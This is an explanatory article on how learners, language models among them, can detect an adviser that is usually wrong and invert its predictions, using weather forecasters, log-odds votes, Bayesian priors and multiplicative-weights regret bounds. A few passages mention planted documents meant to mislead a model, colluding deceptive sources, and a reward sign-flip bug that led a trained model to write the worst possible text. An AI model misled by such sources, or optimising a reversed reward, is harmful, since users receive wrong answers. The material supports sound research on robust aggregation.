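# Can language models detect an adviser who is usually wrong and use its errors?

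## What is a systematically misleading source, and how can a learner respond to it?

A source of yes-or-no predictions is systematically misleading when it is wrong so regularly that its prediction is evidence for the opposite. Suppose that four weather forecasters, A, B, C and D, predict every evening whether the next day will be rainy or sunny, in a town where the two are equally common. A is right on 13 days out of 20, B and C are right half the time, and D is wrong on 19 days out of 20. A learner hears all four forecasts, makes their own and then sees the weather. Nobody tells the learner how accurate the forecasters are, so they can only find out about D by comparing its forecasts with the weather.

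This is a problem in online learning, where a learner makes a prediction each round and then sees the true outcome, which is called outcome feedback. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) describes online learning as a perpetual loop of acting, observing and analyzing, in contrast to batch learning, which analyzes a fixed set of data once and then stops adapting. Researchers call the version with forecasters "prediction with expert advice". An "expert" is any source that issues a prediction each round, however inaccurate, so D is an expert too. Accuracy is the share of rounds on which a source or learner is right, which is 65% for A and 5% for D. Each day's weather shows whether each of the four forecasts was right, so the learner can keep a full record on D without ever following D. In Seldin's contrasting example, a doctor choosing between treatments sees only how the patient fares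 on the chosen treatment.

The usual yardstick is relative, because nothing in the set-up guarantees that any of the experts is good. The learner, as *Robust Online Learning* (2026) states the goal, tries to keep its total loss low compared with that of the best expert in hindsight. The difference is the regret:

regret = (the learner's mistakes) − (the mistakes of the best single expert in hindsight)

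Over 100 days, forecaster A makes about 35 mistakes, the fewest of the four. A learner that makes 40 mistakes has a regret of 5, while one that makes 30 has a regret of −5 because it has beaten every forecaster. Negative regret is possible here because regret compares the learner only with the forecasters, and not with someone who does the opposite of what D says.

A language model can be the learner. Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models almost exactly this task in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*. In each of 100 rounds, four experts say "sunny" or "rainy", the model makes its own forecast, and then it sees the true weather. In one version, an expert is right less than 10% of the time. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, don't change during the task, so the model can learn about the experts only from the text of earlier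 rounds in its prompt. This is called in-context learning.

### Four kinds of bad source

B, C and D all forecast poorly, but only D's forecasts are useful. The clearest account of the difference comes from research on crowdsourcing, where a company pays many people to label images or texts and then has to decide whose labels to trust. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, describe each worker by how often they answer yes when the truth is yes and how often they answer no when the truth is no.

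A random source answers yes equally often whether the correct answer is yes or no. Raykar and Yu call a worker who does this a spammer. The worker may not have understood the criteria, may never have looked at the picture, or may be a bot. Nothing can be learned from B's forecasts, because they have no connection with the weather. A random source is therefore less useful than a hostile one. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) treats the completely random annotator as the worst adversary that can act alone, because its labels carry no information.

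Other sources are biased toward one answer. If a forecaster says "sun" every day, the forecaster's accuracy is the share of sunny days: 50% in the town above, 95% in a desert, and 5% in a place where it rains on 19 days out of 20. In that last place, the record looks just like D's, and the opposite of the forecast would be right 95% of the time. But anyone who knew the climate could do as well by saying "rain" every day, so low accuracy is not enough to show that a source has information to give. Raykar and Yu point out that accuracy depends on how common each outcome is, and their score avoids this problem by measuring only how well a worker tells the two outcomes apart. A forecaster with a milder bias, who says "sun" too readily but sometimes says "rain", can still be informative. A learner can treat that forecaster's "rain" as stronger evidence than "sun" instead of reversing both answers.

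D is one of the sources that can tell rain from sun but report them the wrong way round. An anti-correlated expert is one that is right less often than chance, so its prediction is evidence for the opposite outcome. Many come about by accident. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2016) describes "unintentionally malicious" labelers, who have misunderstood the task and so produce the same reversed labels as a saboteur. Software bugs can also reverse a signal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a code change that flipped the sign of the reward, the score that a model is trained to increase. By itself this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that keeps the model close to natural language, so the model kept writing proper sentences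 of the worst possible kind. The flipped reward still separated good text from bad, but it gave the bad text higher scores.

A model's predictions can be systematically reversed even without a sign error. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes how this can result from a common way of testing predictive models on small data sets. The researcher sets aside one case, trains the model on the rest, predicts the missing case, and repeats this for every case. Suppose five of ten patients are ill. Setting aside an ill patient leaves four ill and five healthy, so a model that has found no real pattern and just predicts the majority will call the missing patient healthy. For the same reason, it will call each healthy patient ill. Reversing its predictions would make all ten correct, but the reversal contains no medical information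 and would be useless for an eleventh patient.

Finally, a source may deceive deliberately. The deceiver knows the answer, or has a good idea of it, and gives the other one. As long as the deceiver flips every answer, no listener can tell this record from an accident. Unlike a crossed wire, though, a deceiver can change its behavior. In the model that *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (2020) studies, the malicious expert decides each round whether to tell the truth, based on everything that has happened so far. Deceivers may also work together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) singles out annotators who collude as a particularly hard case, because agreement between sources is then no longer reassuring.

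According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), models of trust separate beliefs about a partner's competence from beliefs about its willingness to cooperate. B lacks competence, while a lying D is competent but unwilling to cooperate. A D who reads the symbols on the weather map the wrong way round is willing to cooperate and mostly competent, but just as wrong as the liar.

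### What trusting, discounting and inverting earn

A learner who hears D say "sun" can trust the forecast and expect sun. It can discount D, giving the forecast little or no weight, and rely on something else. Or it can invert D, treating "sun" as evidence for rain. Over 100 days, for a learner that has settled on its response from the start, the average results are these:

| Response to D | Days right | Regret |
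|---|---|---|
| Trust D | 5 | 60 |
| Discount D, guess | 50 | 15 |
| Discount D, follow A | 65 | 0 |
| Invert D | 95 | −30 |

A learner that trusts D does very badly, and ignoring D repairs most of the damage if the learner can use A. It is then right on 65 days, compared with 50 if A is unavailable, because a learner that ignores D is only as good as its other sources. Inverting D's forecasts makes the learner right on 95 days, with or without A. A learner can also combine A and D by weighting each forecast by the log-odds that its source is right. This weight is negative for any source that is right less than half the time, so D's forecast counts in reverse.

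A cautious person would naturally discount a misleading source, and much of the practical advice goes no further. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* describes identifying and excluding both spammers and adversaries. Multiplicative weights, a standard online algorithm, in effect does the same, because it shrinks an expert's weight after each error but never makes it negative. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi pose it as an open question whether to discard malicious workers' labels or whether there is a way to use them.

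Their own answer changed as they developed their method, ELICE. It has three versions, and the first two start by checking each worker against a small sample of items with known answers. ELICE 1 then gives random and malicious workers less weight than good ones, without treating random and malicious workers as different kinds. ELICE 2 first measures how predictable each worker's record is. A worker who guesses at random is unpredictable and gets a low weight. A worker who is nearly always wrong is as predictable as one who is nearly always right, so ELICE 2 gives this worker a high weight and flips their labels before counting them. Both versions use the same checks, but ELICE 2 gets more information from them because its designers allowed for the possibility that a bad worker could be useful.

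### Why detecting D is not the same as inverting D

A learner detects a misleading source by concluding from the outcomes that it is right less often than chance. Ranking the forecasters is not enough. If the town had only A, B and C, the forecaster ranked last would be tossing a coin. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi call a labeler random if it makes between 35% and 65% mistakes, and bad only if it makes more. The exact threshold is a convention, but some threshold is necessary. D's error rate is well above 65%. Someone tossing a coin would be right on at most one of 20 days about once in 50,000 attempts.

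To discount D, a learner only has to notice that A does better. It needs no view on whether D is random or reversed. To invert D, the learner has to see that D's accuracy is below one half, have some reason to think the pattern will last, and turn "sun" into "rain" each evening before making its forecast. A learner might manage the first step but not the last. For example, it might correctly write down "D: 5 right out of 100" and then spend the next 100 days following A. A learner can also invert D on the first evening without having detected anything, if a friend has told it to do the opposite of whatever D says.

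Some work on language models builds in this separation. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) proposes a reasoning procedure in which a model estimates how far it can trust its peers before combining their information. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, build the separation into their scoring. They show a model two histories of the same partner and record whether its choice changes when the evidence calls for a change. They separately record whether each choice had the lowest expected cost. A learner that used to trust D and now ignores D does well on the first measure but falls short on the second, because a better response to the same evidence was available.

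Many tests of models under bad advice measure only whether the model resists it. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, define resistance as the share of originally correct answers that a model keeps after seeing what its peers say. In the weather example, suppose the learner's original answer is "rain", which is correct, and D says "sun". A learner that trusts D switches to "sun" and fails. A learner that discounts D and one that inverts D both say "rain", so they get the same resistance score.

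The two learners can behave differently on a day when a learner's own inclination is "sun", D also says "sun", and it is going to rain. The discounting learner keeps its wrong answer, while D's agreement gives the inverting learner a reason to change its mind. Song and colleagues have a second score, utility, which is the share of originally wrong answers that a model corrects. Utility would reflect this difference in a suitable yes-or-no task, but most questions in their benchmark have several options, so knowing that one answer is wrong does not reveal the right one. Also, a peer's record in the benchmark shows how often the peer agreed with the model, rather than how often it was right.

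Resistance scores have another, better-known problem. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated New York, observes that a model can look safer either because it has become more discerning or because it has stopped listening to anyone. The study's remedy is to score the rejection of malicious advice together with the acceptance of benign advice. This combined score identifies a model that has stopped listening, but it cannot distinguish a model that ignores D from one that inverts D's advice, because both reject that advice and accept A's.

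In the weather task, accuracy can show whether a learner uses D. A is the only other forecaster with any information, so a learner that ignores D will be right at most 65% of the time on average, however it combines the rest. A learner that is right on 90 days out of 100 is using D.

### Where language models meet such sources

Language models now receive advice from users, retrieved documents, software tools and other models. Chu and Huang write that an agent working with others must decide whose advice to follow, which tasks to hand over and when to check the result. All the bad sources described above can appear in this work. A reviewing model may approve everything it sees. A tool may return 1 for "safe" where the instructions say that 1 means "unsafe", because a programmer swapped the labels. Someone may have planted a document to mislead the model. If the model ignores the tool with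 the swapped labels, it avoids the errors but loses a detector that works well once its outputs are reversed.

A model needs feedback on outcomes to detect an anti-correlated source from its record. A coding agent that runs the tests after each suggestion from a colleague could tally how often the colleague is right, much like the person listening to four forecasters. A model that summarizes a document and never learns whether the document was right cannot keep such a tally, though it may have other grounds for suspicion, such as its own knowledge of the subject.

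## How much is an adviser who is usually wrong worth?

Suppose that A and D both say "sun" one evening, and the learner already knows that A is right 65% of the time and D 5%. A's forecast is evidence for sun, while D's is evidence for rain because D is usually wrong. To work out which evidence is stronger, assume that sun and rain are equally common, that each forecaster is as accurate on sunny days as on rainy ones, and that their errors are independent given the weather, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another.

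A says "sun" before 65% of sunny days and 35% of rainy days, so hearing "sun" from A multiplies the odds of sun by 65/35, or 1.86. D says "sun" before 5% of sunny days and 95% of rainy days, so hearing it from D divides the odds of sun by 19. The odds start even, and the learner can apply both factors because the errors are independent. If both say "sun", the odds are about 10 to 1 against sun, or a 91% chance of rain.

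Multiplying odds amounts to adding their logarithms, so the learner can also treat the calculation as a vote. It counts "sun" as +1 and "rain" as −1, and gives each forecaster of accuracy p the log-odds weight:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The learner forecasts sun if the weighted sum is above zero. A's weight is +0.62, B's and C's are 0, and D's is −2.94. On this evening the sum is −2.32, so the learner forecasts rain.

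*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) showed that no rule is right more often than the weighted vote under these conditions. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. When A and D both say "sun", either both are right or both are wrong. Both are right on about 3% of all days (0.65 × 0.05), and both are wrong on about 33% (0.35 × 0.95). The learner does best by betting on the more common case, which the weighted vote always picks.

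D's weight is almost five times the size of A's, so the learner does the opposite of what D says every evening, whatever A says. A only affects how sure the learner can be, which is 91% if A agrees with D and 97% if A disagrees. Five independent forecasters as good as A would all have to agree to outvote D. A simple majority vote would need 29 of them to be right as often as a learner that just inverts D.

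A misleading source can make a vote much less accurate if the vote doesn't allow negative weights. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives the example of five voters, two who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. The best voter alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7% and a vote weighted by log-odds 92.7%, because the weaker voters can break a tie between the two strong ones. If one of the strong voters is replaced by someone who is right 10% of the time, the simple majority's accuracy falls to 63.5%. The weighted vote's accuracy stays at 92.7%, because the negative weight makes the new voter as useful as the old one.

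Romaniega Sancho nevertheless avoids negative weights for real elections, because they would mean counting a citizen's vote for the other side. This fairness concern has little force for a panel of AI models. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, studied panels of models that judge which of two answers is better. In theory, a judge with 30% accuracy is worth as much as one with 70%, and if every judge's accuracy is known, dropping a judge never improves the estimates. In practice, the accuracies have to be estimated from a sample with known answers. On one benchmark, Li compared all 174 judges with the top five, correcting both panels' combined probabilities. The full panel had about half the log loss, a measure that penalizes confident errors most. But the comparison did not isolate the effect of judges below chance, and Li attributes the gain partly to disagreement among the judges,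 which helps identify difficult questions.

Negative weights also appear when researchers calculate the best way to combine a language model's answers with scores from a second model that checks the reasoning. According to *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), answers with low scores consistently get negative weights, so a badly reasoned answer counts as evidence against its own conclusion.

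### The information in a forecast

Information theory gives a second measure of D's worth. Before any forecast, the learner's uncertainty about the next day's weather is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. After a forecast from a source of accuracy p, the remaining uncertainty is the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The forecast has therefore supplied 1 − H(p) bits.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Log-odds weight | Bits per forecast |
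|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | +0.62 | 0.07 |
| B and C | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5% | −2.94 | 0.71 |

The formula gives the same result for 5% as for 95%, so D's forecasts are as informative as those of a forecaster who is almost always right. They contain about eleven times as much information as A's.

### How quickly the outcomes reveal D

A learner that doesn't know D's accuracy has to estimate it by comparing D's forecasts with the weather. Suppose it considers two possibilities: D is right 5% of the time, or D is tossing a coin. An error has a probability of 95% in the first case and 50% in the second, so each error multiplies the odds of "5% accurate" by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. If the learner thought both possibilities equally likely at first, five days of errors bring the odds to about 25 to 1. A correct forecast divides the odds by 10, but correct forecasts are rare if D is 5% accurate. After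 20 days with one correct forecast, the odds are about 20,000 to 1.

Each day of D's record adds, on average, 0.71 bits of evidence that D is not tossing a coin. This is exactly the information in one of its forecasts, because both equal 1 − H(p). A's record adds only 0.07 bits a day. To reach odds of 25 to 1 against coin-tossing, the learner needs about a week of D's forecasts but about 70 days of A's, so with outcome feedback it can find out that D is reversed long before it can be confident that A is better than chance.

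Five days is quick, but the learner can still mistake a coin-tosser for D. A coin-tosser is wrong five days running one time in 32, and the chance that at least one of B and C starts this way is about 6%. The number of days needed also depends on what the learner expects at the start. If it thought only one forecaster in 100 was like D and the rest tossed coins, it would need eight straight errors before "5% accurate" became the likelier explanation.

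A real learner has no reason to consider only 5% and 50%. It can start by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, a starting belief, or prior, that statisticians write as Beta(1,1). After c correct forecasts and w errors, its belief is Beta(c + 1, w + 1), which gives:

estimated accuracy = (c + 1) / (c + w + 2)

weight = ln((c + 1) / (w + 1))

It is as if the learner had seen one correct forecast and one error before the first evening. Berend and Kontorovich proved that these weights are the best possible for a learner with this prior. For D they develop as follows:

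| D's record | Odds of "5% accurate" against "coin" | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 error | 1.9 | 33% | −0.69 |
| 5 errors | 25 | 14% | −1.79 |
| 19 errors, 1 correct | 20,000 | 9% | −2.30 |

After five errors, the learner assigns a 98% probability to D's accuracy being below one half. If it used the raw record, its estimate of D's accuracy would be 0% and D's weight would be minus infinity, so D alone would decide every vote. Berend and Kontorovich compared several rules in a simulation with five experts, whose accuracies they drew uniformly between 0 and 1. The Beta(1,1) rule did better than the other two rules that learned from the record. A simple majority was right only half the time on average, because misleading experts were as common as good ones.

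### More than two possible answers

Inverting D works so well because "not sun" means "rain", which is only true of a question with two options. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, use the corresponding weight for K options to combine the answers of several language models. It assumes that a source, when wrong, is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers:

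weight = ln(p (K − 1) / (1 − p))

This weight is negative only if p is below 1/K, the accuracy of blind guessing. If a source is right 30% of the time, its answer to a yes-or-no question should count as evidence for the opposite answer. On a question with four options, the same source has a weight of +0.25, because its answer is still more likely than any other single answer.

On a four-option question, a source that is right 5% of the time has a weight of −1.85, so its choice of an option counts as evidence against that option, but the benefit is small. The learner rules out that option, guesses among the other three and is right about 32% of the time. The source provides 0.21 bits of information per answer, compared with 1.63 bits from a source that is right 95% of the time. A source that is always wrong is as valuable as one that is always right only when there are two options.

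The exception is a source whose errors follow a pattern. If a programming mistake makes a tool return the option after the correct one, the tool is never right, but its output always identifies the correct option. To use such a pattern, a learner needs a confusion matrix, which records how often the source gives each answer for each true answer. With four options, this means estimating 12 numbers instead of one, which takes many more outcomes. Rozza and colleagues use only one number per model.

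### Uneven and shared errors

Even with two options, the weight can mislead if a source is biased toward one answer. Suppose it rains on 95% of days, and a forecaster says "sun" before every sunny day and before 60% of the rainy ones. The forecaster is right on 43% of days, so the log-odds weight is negative. But whenever the forecaster says "rain", it rains, so a learner that reversed that forecast would be wrong every time. The learner can avoid this mistake by keeping separate records for sunny and rainy days and using them to work out what each forecast implies.

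The learner should also count the climate as evidence by adding the logarithm of its odds to the vote. Suppose D worked in this rainy place and was right 5% of the time on both rainy and sunny days. Its forecast of "rain" would favor sun by 19 to 1, but the climate favors rain by 19 to 1, so the learner would be left with even odds. When one outcome is rare, even an adviser who is almost always wrong may not justify confidently predicting the opposite of what it says.

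Berend and Kontorovich consider independence their only truly restrictive assumption, since a learner can easily estimate how common each outcome is. Five independent forecasters like A could outvote D. But if all five repeat the same weather model, they are worth no more than one. The formula would still count them five times and give a result against D, although the correct odds are about 10 to 1 the other way.

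Weighting correlated forecasters separately can also miss information. Suppose B picks its forecast by tossing a coin, and a new forecaster, E, tells the truth when B says "sun" and lies when B says "rain". Each is right half the time, so both get a weight of zero, even though their forecasts together reveal the weather every evening.

A learner can deal with both problems by dropping the weights and counting how often each outcome followed each combination of forecasts. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes this method for groups of up to 13 language models. The method inverts a misleading source automatically, because the counts show which outcome usually follows. But it needs a lot of data. Four forecasters can produce 16 combinations, so 100 days of forecasts would give about six days per combination, and 13 forecasters can produce 8,192 combinations.

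### Whether the learner considers a reversed source possible

Beta(1,1) allows for accuracies below 50%. A learner whose prior rules them out can never invert D, however many outcomes it sees. Suppose it considers only accuracies between 50% and 100%, all equally plausible. After five straight errors, it puts D's accuracy at 57%, and further errors only bring the estimate closer to 50%. D's weight shrinks toward zero but never turns negative, so this learner ends up discounting D even though it sees the same outcomes as the others.

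Philosophers who study testimony have modeled both kinds of learner, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the models. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model (2003), a reliable source always tells the truth, and an unreliable one gives answers unrelated to the truth. With the usual settings, the listener always puts the chance of a correct report between 50% and 100%. In Erik Olsson's model (2011), the listener's beliefs cover every accuracy from 0 to 100%, so a source can also be a consistent liar or an instrument with a reversed scale.

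With outcome feedback, Bovens and Hartmann's listener would soon conclude that every forecaster in the weather example, A as well as D, answers at random. The listener assumes that a source either always tells the truth or answers at random, so it would judge each forecaster to be random after its first mistake.

Merdes and colleagues point out, though, that if consistent liars are rare, ignoring the possibility of them may make a listener more accurate, because it will never mistake an honest source for a liar. A is a good forecaster but is wrong on both of the first two days about one time in eight, and a learner that started from Beta(1,1) would then reverse A's forecasts. A prior that leans toward trust but still allows for liars is a reasonable compromise. Merdes and colleagues use Beta(2,1), which puts a source's accuracy at 67% before it has said anything. With outcome feedback, a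 learner that starts there gives D a weight of zero after one error and a negative weight after two, so its initial trust hardly delays it. It also wrongly reverses A's forecasts after two errors, but with a weight of −0.41 instead of the −1.10 it would give starting from Beta(1,1).

Allowing for liars helps a listener much less if it never learns the truth. In Merdes and colleagues' simulations, a listener hears ten reports from one source about one claim, and judges the source by whether the reports fit its own beliefs. Starting from even odds on the claim and mild trust in the source, Olsson's listener, which allows for liars, did hardly any better against them than Bovens and Hartmann's, which doesn't. This is because Olsson's listener can come to trust a liar. In his equations, the first lie raises the listener's confidence in the false answer from 50% to 67%. The second lie agrees with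 what the listener now believes, so the listener raises its estimate of the liar's accuracy from 67% to 70%. Knowing how often such claims are true helped Olsson's listener, but it still made large errors in many cases.

False assumptions about a source can leave a learner worse off than having no source. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) simulates a learner that has to find the best of 50 actions with random rewards. The learner knows it is in one of 500 possible worlds, but not which one. Before it starts, it sees some of an expert's results, but not the actions that produced them, and it assumes the expert always took the best action. Regret is the reward the learner loses compared with always taking the best action.

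The researchers then broke this assumption in two ways. A mistaken expert sometimes took the best action and otherwise took one of the others at random. At worst, its data didn't help the learner. An adversarial expert mixed in results that pointed to a false world, and this world was chosen so that a learner who believed in it would pick the worst possible action. When these results made up enough of the data, the learner's regret was higher than it would have been with no expert data. The learner could not consider that the expert might be misleading, so it could only conclude that it was in the false world.

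Jarne Ornia and colleagues also built a learner that estimates the expert's behavior while it learns about the world, and chooses each round whether to learn from the expert's result or its own. They tested it with an expert who took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. In worlds where a good expert's results would have been very informative, a learner that trusted this expert kept losing reward, while the learner that modeled the expert learned to discount the expert's results and switched to its own. The researchers did not test this learner with the adversarial expert, whose data it might have been able to invert, and their method assumes that an expert's behavior never changes.

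## Why do standard online learning algorithms ignore such an expert instead of inverting it?

A Bayesian learner can invert D because it estimates how accurate each forecaster is. Standard online algorithms instead aim to do almost as well as the best expert on a list, whatever the outcomes. In the weather example, a learner can do this by following A and ignoring D.

### The weighted majority algorithm

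Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, gave the original form of multiplicative weights. It works like this:

1. Start every expert with a weight of 1.
2. Each round, add up the weights of the experts who say "sun" and of those who say "rain", and forecast whichever has the larger total.
3. After seeing the outcome, multiply the weight of every expert who was wrong by a fixed number β, which is less than 1.

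In the original version, the algorithm performs step 3 only when its own forecast was wrong, but Littlestone and Warmuth's guarantees also hold if it does so every round. If β is 0, one error permanently reduces an expert's weight to 0, so the algorithm has no experts left to use once they have all made a mistake. A positive β avoids this.

Here are six days with β = 1/2. The numbers in brackets are the total weights on each side.

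| Day | Say "sun" | Say "rain" | Algorithm | Weather | D's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (1) | B, C, D (3) | rain | sun | 1/2 |
| 2 | B, D (1) | A, C (1.5) | rain | rain | 1/4 |
| 3 | B, C (0.75) | A, D (1.25) | rain | sun | 1/8 |
| 4 | C, D (0.63) | A, B (0.75) | rain | rain | 1/16 |
| 5 | A, B (0.75) | C, D (0.31) | sun | sun | 1/32 |
| 6 | A, B, D (0.78) | C (0.13) | sun | rain | 1/64 |

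The algorithm was wrong on three of the six days, while a learner that inverted D from the start would have been right every day. On day 6, D's "sun" was the best evidence for rain, but the algorithm counted it as 1/32 of a vote for sun. After 19 errors, D's weight would be 1/524,288. Halving a positive weight never makes it negative, so the algorithm can only discount D, however many errors D makes.

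Standard algorithms have enough information to invert D. Its weight of 1/64 is the result of six halvings, so anyone who knows that six days have passed can work out that D was wrong on all of them. Anand and colleagues point out that multiplicative weights and the Bayesian vote with log-odds weights both use the number of mistakes each expert has made, and differ only in how they turn that number into a vote. In the version of their task with an expert like D, where the best expert was right 60–70% of the time, a simple majority vote was right in 38.0% of rounds, multiplicative weights in 60.2% and the Bayesian vote in 93.5%.

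Multiplicative weights is the correct Bayesian method in some worlds. Suppose that the weather matches one expert's forecast except on a random 20% of days, and that the learner doesn't know which expert it is. Anand and colleagues show that the best learner in this world uses multiplicative weights with β = 1/4, because that expert is a quarter as likely to be wrong as right. D's errors are then only evidence that D is not that expert, and give no reason to expect the opposite of what D says.

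### What the algorithm guarantees

Littlestone and Warmuth's proof needs only one good expert. With β = 1/2, whenever the algorithm is wrong, experts holding at least half of the total weight were wrong too, and their weights halve. The total therefore falls to three quarters of its previous value or less. With four experts, after M mistakes by the algorithm it is at most 4 × (3/4)^M. But an expert who has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Putting the two together gives:

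M ≤ 2.41 × (m + 2)

The 2 is the base-2 logarithm of the number of experts, so even a very long list of experts adds little. D's only role in the proof is to lose weight.

A made 35 mistakes in 100 days, so this limit is 89, which is too high to be useful. A randomized version does much better. It forecasts "sun" with a probability equal to sun's share of the weight, which would have been 86% on day 6, instead of always following the larger total. This is equivalent to picking one expert at random, in proportion to the weights, and repeating that expert's forecast.

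Randomizing helps a learner against an opponent who can work out what it will do. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) gives the example of two experts who always disagree. The opponent can always choose the opposite of what a deterministic learner forecasts, so the learner is wrong every time, even though one of the experts is right at least half the time. According to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023), the best randomized learner is expected to make almost exactly half as many mistakes in the worst case as the best deterministic learner.

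The usual guarantee for the randomized version limits its expected regret, meaning the average over the learner's own random choices. Seldin proves a limit of √(2T ln N) for N experts and T rounds, with β chosen to suit both numbers. A tighter analysis halves this:

expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With four experts and 100 days, that is 8.3 mistakes, and the right β is about 0.72. For large N and T, no algorithm can guarantee noticeably less. Seldin argues that if all the experts toss coins, any learner will be wrong half the time on average, but the luckiest of the N experts will make about √(T ln N / 2) fewer mistakes. With only four experts, the best possible guarantee is somewhat lower. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) collects formulas that give about 6.3 mistakes for 100 days, but exact values are known only for up to five experts.

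A second form of the guarantee, the small-loss version, depends on the number of mistakes the best expert makes instead of the number of rounds. If that expert makes L mistakes, *Robust Online Learning* bounds the learner's expected number of mistakes by L plus a term of the order of √(L ln N) + ln N. A learner with a nearly perfect expert on its list therefore has very little regret, however many rounds it plays.

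Both versions compare the learner with the best expert on the list. In Anand and colleagues' test, multiplicative weights made about 40 mistakes in 100 rounds. That is about five more than an expert who is right 65% of the time would make, which is well within the algorithm's guarantee. The Bayesian vote made only six or seven mistakes. The gap between the two methods doesn't count as regret, because "the opposite of D" was not on the list.

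### Adding the opposite of each expert

To use the errors of a forecaster who is usually wrong, the learner pairs each forecaster with an imaginary one who always says the opposite, then runs the same algorithm on all eight. *Robust Online Learning* stresses that the guarantee holds for any set of experts, including ones the learner has constructed.

By day 6 of the example, the opposite of D has been right all five times, so its weight is still 1. The total for rain is now 1.31 and the total for sun is 1.03, so the algorithm correctly forecasts rain. The longer list doesn't prevent every mistake. B is wrong on the first two days, so on day 3 the opposite of B has a high weight and helps produce a wrong forecast.

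Doubling the list replaces ln N with ln 2N, an increase of 0.69 whatever the value of N. For 100 days in the weather town, the guarantees are:

| | Four forecasters | Four forecasters and their opposites |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of the best predictor on the list | 35 | 5 |
| Limit on expected regret, √(T ln N / 2) | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| Limit on expected mistakes | 43.3 | 15.2 |
| Small-loss limit with β = 1/2 | 51.3 | 11.1 |

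The last row uses Littlestone and Warmuth's formula for the randomized algorithm:

expected mistakes ≤ (ln N + L ln(1/β)) / (1 − β)

Adding the opposites raises the limit on regret by about two mistakes, but the best predictor on the list then makes 30 fewer. The learner's regret against the original four forecasters is therefore guaranteed to be about −20 or lower. The advantage grows with time because the limit on regret increases with the square root of T, while the benefit of inverting D increases in proportion to T. Over 10,000 days, adding the opposites raises the limit by 19 mistakes and reduces the best predictor's mistakes by 3,000.

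If none of the forecasters is reversed, adding their opposites slightly weakens the learner's guarantee with no benefit. Giving the opposites less weight at the start reduces this effect. In Littlestone and Warmuth's bounds, ln N then becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the total starting weight to the expert's own. If each real forecaster starts at 1 and each opposite at 0.1, the total is 4.4. The logarithm is then 1.48 for the real forecasters, slightly above the 1.39 for the original list. For the opposites it is 3.78, which raises the small-loss limit in the table from 11.1 to 14.5 mistakes. Like a Beta(2,1) prior, these starting weights favor trusting a source but still allow for the possibility that it is reversed.

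A learner can add other predictors in the same way. Including "always sun" and "always rain" brings the list to ten and raises the limit on regret only slightly, to 10.7, which is worthwhile in a place that is usually sunny or usually rainy. The learner could even list every possible rule for turning four forecasts into one. There are 16 combinations of forecasts and two possible answers to each, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, rules. They include the Bayesian vote and any rule that exploits a pattern across several forecasters. The limit on regret rises to 23.5 mistakes in 100 days, so listing every rule is worthwhile only if one of them is much better than any single forecaster or opposite. The amount of computation also grows quickly, because the algorithm has to keep a weight for every rule, and with 13 forecasters the number of rules would have more than 2,000 digits.

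### Negative weights and corrections

Doubling the list has the same effect as allowing negative weights. A vote for the opposite of D is a vote against D, so the learner can subtract one weight from the other:

net weight = β^(errors) − β^(correct forecasts)

After six errors and no correct forecasts, D's net weight is 1/64 − 1, or −0.98. A net weight, like a log-odds weight, is negative whenever the forecaster has been wrong more often than right.

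The weights differ greatly in size, though. After 100 days with β = 1/2, the opposite of D has about a billion times the weight of A, while in the log-odds vote D's weight is less than five times the size of A's. Multiplicative weights soon relies on whichever predictor has the best record, but a log-odds vote combines several. Suppose there are only three forecasters, all independent and each right on 35% of days. Inverting any one of them gives 65% accuracy, and the guarantee for the doubled list is relative to that figure. The log-odds vote inverts all three and takes the majority, which is right on 72% of days.

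Another approach, the bias-detecting online learner, replaces the list of forecasters with a list of corrections. Each correction is a rule for changing a forecast, which is now a probability, such as "move a tenth of the way toward rain". The learner gives the corrections positive weights that add up to 1, then makes a forecast that their weighted average would leave unchanged. Such a forecast always exists if the corrections are continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes a corrected forecast jump. Once the outcome is known, the learner calculates how well each correction would have done and shifts weight toward the better ones. Over time, this ensures that no correction on the list would have improved its forecasts by much on average.

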